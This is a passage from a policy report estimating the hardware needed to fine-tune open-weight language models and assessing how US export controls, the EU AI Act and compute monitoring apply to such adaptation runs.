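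By the memory count, a single 24 GB card can hold an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters, and a streaming program could fully fine-tune the model on the same card. The researchers had no need to save memory, so they used the hardware they had. The hardware in a paper like this is an upper limit on what the job needs, and an analyst who treats it as the minimum will overestimate the requirement.

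*Puro-2B* (2026) is a rare paper that directly explains why a laboratory chose its GPUs. The laboratory trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on RTX 5090s because "policy and cost constraints" kept it from using newer datacenter chips such as the GB200. The $5,090 budget in the paper's title buys about 16,400 GPU-hours at the quoted price of $0.31 per hour. Although the RTX 5090 is not a datacenter chip, it is still above the export-control threshold.

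The best-known military example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by adapting one of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama models for military dialogue and question answering. They used about 100,000 dialogue records. Reuters did not identify the hardware, but a model of this size falls in the table's second size group.

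At an assumed 300 tokens per record, the data would total 30 million tokens. A single RTX 3090 could fully fine-tune a model of that size on this data in about 24 hours per pass, and quantized fine-tuning would need less memory and somewhat less time. The researchers may well have used something faster, but nothing about the size of the model or the data suggests that they had to.

Published cases are a biased sample, since military researchers can leave out what hardware they used or not publish at all. ChatBIT also started from a model released in 2023, when the best downloadable models were far smaller. Someone starting today could choose DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5. Fine-tuning either would take a few days and require one to two terabytes of RAM, with much the same class of GPU.

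## What the result means for export controls and for monitoring computing

Full fine-tuning of the running example takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A server with eight H100s can do that in about 23 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. The new US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies allows the equivalent of about 760 H100s, with no limit on how long they run. Export controls therefore do little to stop people from adapting models that anyone can download. They have more effect on training new models and on services with many users.

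### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US rules restricted selling controlled chips to Chinese companies but not renting them the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the Singapore company Megaspeed filled datacenters across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

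Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send controlled chips to a foreign datacenter if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single datacenter or to several that share work over a network, and an operator may need a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

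Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

| Hardware | What it was used for | Aggregate TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four RTX 4090s | Full fine-tuning, 72 billion | 21,140 | 0.2% |
| Eight H100s | One standard server | 126,656 | 1.1% |
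| Eight B200s | Quantized fine-tuning, 744 billion | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| 64 GB300s | Reinforcement learning, Kimi K3 | 3.8 million | 32% |
| 758 H100s | – | 12 million | 100% |

RTX 3090s and other cards below the threshold don't count towards the limit. Even the 10.7 TB of training state needed to fully fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 would fit in the memory of about 135 H100s, which is less than a fifth of the limit.

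Training a new model takes much more computing than fine-tuning one. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That would take five months on 758 such chips. Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on the same chips and the same amount of text would take 14 months, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with its rivals.

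This fits the stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and it refers to computing power on a scale suited to "training or running" them. The dangers it lists include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A small adapted model might contribute to some of these, but the 12,000,000 limit does not stop anyone from making such a model.

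Chip sales have no comparable minimum. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporting controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company requires a licence even if the company is located elsewhere, unless an exception applies. A Chinese company's office in Norway may need a licence to buy one H100, while a Norwegian datacenter could rent it 750 of them without a licence. Under a separate Commerce policy statement from May 2025, providing chips to train a model can require a licence even for small jobs, but only if the provider knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in one of these countries.

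In practice, renting may be harder than the limit suggests. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers have told cloud companies they will get no GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Cards that comply with the export limits were also running short in China. Such shortages hurt a company that needs thousands of cards much more than someone who needs one.

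European rules count training operations instead of chips, and the running example falls even further below their thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over two million times as many as the running example. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, a third is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 600,000 times as many as the running example.

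### What chip controls can still slow down

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware controls are futile because better software gets more out of weaker chips. Their main example is Tencent, which used Nvidia's H20, a chip then legal to sell to China, for its own large model. The long training times above count against this broad claim about AI development. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that chip controls can't stop people from adapting released models.

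Some supporters of controls accept the narrower claim. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing large-scale computing but recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. US policy on model weights has also excluded open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed even that control.

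The verdict table firmly supports the narrower claim for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and supports it less directly for models of up to a trillion. A published run of DeepSeek-V3 on two RTX A6000s would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. For Kimi K3, the lack of software is currently a more effective barrier than any chip rule, though that may change.

Defenders of the controls usually have other activities in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that reinforcement learning was still cheap, but that developers would soon spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on it, and that access to chips would then separate the leaders from everyone else. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, argued in 2025 that China's models could match American ones, but that its smaller stock of chips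 still limited how widely it could use them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would help protect America's lead in AI. According to TechSpot, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, lobbied for loose controls on the grounds that American companies competing abroad would help push back against Chinese rivals. Neither Moolenaar's argument nor Huang's depends on whether people can fine-tune a downloaded model.

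The claim about reinforcement learning holds for a model like Kimi K3 writing very long answers, where a single round from host memory would take about a week, but not for small models, which an RTX 3090 can probably train within a day. The remote-access limit is too high to prevent modest reinforcement learning on the largest model, because the LMSYS run on Kimi K3 used only a third of that limit.

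Export controls slow repeated experiments less when the runs can be split across several cards. Fifty quantized runs of the running example would take about 33 days on one RTX A6000, a little over three days on ten, and 14 hours on a server with eight H100s. The extra cards would be an inconvenient expense for a company and could be unaffordable for an individual. The case that controls slow experiments is much stronger for full fine-tuning of a 671-billion-parameter model, where one run takes 19 days with SSD offloading.

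Serving many users takes far more computation than fine-tuning. If a million people each got 5,000 tokens a day from the adapted 72-billion-parameter model, at 2 operations per parameter per token, the model would need 7.3 × 10²⁰ operations a day, about 170 times the entire fine-tuning run. That would require at least 280 RTX 3090s or 21 H100s, and probably several times as many, because generating text uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. But a hundred users could share the three RTX 3090s that hold the 4-bit model. Export controls can therefore limit a national chatbot or a mass surveillance system, but not a tool for a small team.

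Export controls could also limit future open-weight models, and this indirect effect may matter more than any of those above. The best downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which need large numbers of chips to train the next ones. If the controls slow Moonshot AI, they also reduce what everyone else can download and adapt a year later. This would not affect models already available, and it works only as long as nobody else releases equally good weights. Amazon and Meta also publish large models.

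### Controlling memory instead

Since fine-tuning depends more on memory than on speed, a government could try to control memory. The United States already does so in part. Its January 2026 licensing policy for China limits memory bandwidth, and the letter that restricted Nvidia's H20 also referred to bandwidth.

A bandwidth limit would hinder text generation more than fine-tuning. The 1,400 GB/s limit mentioned in press reports would also not cover any card in the running example's setups. To cover the RTX 3090, the limit would have to be under 936 GB/s, which would also cover the RTX 5080, a popular 16 GB gaming card. To cover the RTX A6000, the limit would have to be under 768 GB/s, which would add the RTX 5070 Ti and Apple's M3 Ultra.

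A limit on memory capacity would be more relevant. A limit covering every GPU with 48 GB or more would restrict the RTX A6000 and RTX PRO 5000, the most convenient cards for quantized fine-tuning. It would also affect engineers, film studios and hospitals that buy these cards for other work, and desktop computers with shared memory would need an exemption. Its main effect on fine-tuning would be to move the work to two or three 24 GB cards, or to one 24 GB card that streams the model from host memory. A 24 GB limit would cover much of the high-end gaming market but not the 16 GB cards that can fully fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model.

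Host memory would be hard to control, although in theory controlling it would be the most effective option because it most limits full fine-tuning and the adaptation of very large models. RAM comes in small modules, and the running example's 872 GB fits in 14 modules of 64 GB, the same product that companies put in servers for databases, payroll and web hosting. A rule against machines with over a terabyte would cover many ordinary servers, and buyers could add modules after delivery. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT also makes current types of RAM, so American restrictions would raise prices in China more than they would cut off supply. SSDs can replace part of the RAM, but this makes fine-tuning slower.

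Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to exclude small-scale computing applies especially strongly here. A memory rule strict enough to prevent fine-tuning would affect almost everyone who buys a computer, whereas an export rule on chips affects a few companies that make very expensive products.

### What an adaptation run leaves to see

On the chip, fine-tuning looks like hours or days of heavy, regular work, as does rendering a film or running a scientific simulation. If the whole computer draws 600 watts, full fine-tuning of the running example on an RTX 3090 would use roughly 24 kWh, a little less than an average American household uses in a day.

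Researchers have proposed chips that keep better records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that datacenter chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training. The plan is for large training runs, and simple arithmetic shows why it suits them. If inspectors examine s chips out of N, the chance that they miss a run on k chips is about

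(1 − s/N)ᵏ

Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding a particular run. They would have to examine about 3,900 chips if the run used 758, 312,000 if it used one eight-GPU server, and 950,000 if it used a single chip. Such a system would not cover gaming cards anyway.

A datacenter operator can see how many GPUs a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Training a new model occupies hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, with constant traffic between servers. The running example needs only one machine, so it creates no traffic between servers. It loads about 145 GB at the start and, if the customer trains adapters, saves as little as 0.4 GB at the end. An operator might recognize this as fine-tuning, but most fine-tuning is harmless, and the operator would need to see the training data to judge its purpose. Companies that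 offer fine-tuning as a service, such as Fireworks AI, could screen the training data that customers upload, but this would cover only customers who choose to use such a service.

Tracking purchases can reveal large shipments. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China, which would be roughly 750,000 to a million accelerators. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. They acknowledge that some of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers. Their stronger evidence is that servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers are likely to reach. Their company,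 SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data, but the trade figures are public.

The same method can't find a fine-tuning workstation, because a used gaming card and a terabyte of RAM cost far less than one AI server, and engineering firms order similar machines. The notices for License Exception NAC and Micro Center's form for RTX 5090 buyers record some smaller purchases, but only of controlled cards.

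### Which way the hardware floor is moving

Fine-tuning methods have cut memory needs sharply, while the leading open-weight models have grown. The table compares documented runs that trained adapters on models close in size to the largest available at the time.

| Date | Model | Parameters | GPU memory | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | LLaMA | 65 billion | 48 GB | Ordinary amount |
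| March 2024 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | 48 GB | Ordinary amount |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | about 70 GB | 1.2–1.3 TB |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 48 GB | 2 TB |

The GPU memory used in these runs has hardly changed in three years, although the models have grown 15-fold. (The 2026 figure assumes that both RTX 4090s were standard 24 GB cards.) Host memory has grown, partly because the last two runs kept the frozen model in 16 bits, while the first two kept it in 4 bits. Export controls apply to the GPU, so larger models have made adaptation more expensive without making it more dependent on controlled chips.

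Full fine-tuning of a model with 72 billion parameters needed 1.15 TB of GPU memory with the 2019 method. By 2026, the same job ran on 24 GB cards with about 1 TiB of RAM, and FlashAdamW had cut the bytes per parameter by more than half. Over a similar period, the largest well-known open-weight models grew from 65 billion parameters in February 2023 to 405 billion in July 2024, a trillion in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion in 2026. Using the largest model therefore takes far more memory than it did three years ago. At 4 bits, LLaMA-65B fitted on one workstation card, while Kimi K3 takes 1.5 TB.

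The memory needed to fine-tune a model of a given ability falls each year. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark score halved about every three months. Benchmarks can exaggerate such progress, because developers train with them in mind, but even if the number halved only once a year, a 9-billion-parameter model would match the ability of a 72-billion-parameter model after three years. A single gaming card can already fine-tune a model of that smaller size with any method.

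Hardware below the TPP limits, which date from October 2023, is improving. The largest workstation card under the limits had 48 GB of memory then. Since late 2025, buyers have been able to get a card with 72 GB, or a small desktop computer with 128 GB of shared memory. Software can change the minimum hardware requirement even faster. For example, a program that streamed Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would cut the memory needed to train adapters on it to about a third. Any published minimum should therefore include its date and the program it assumes.
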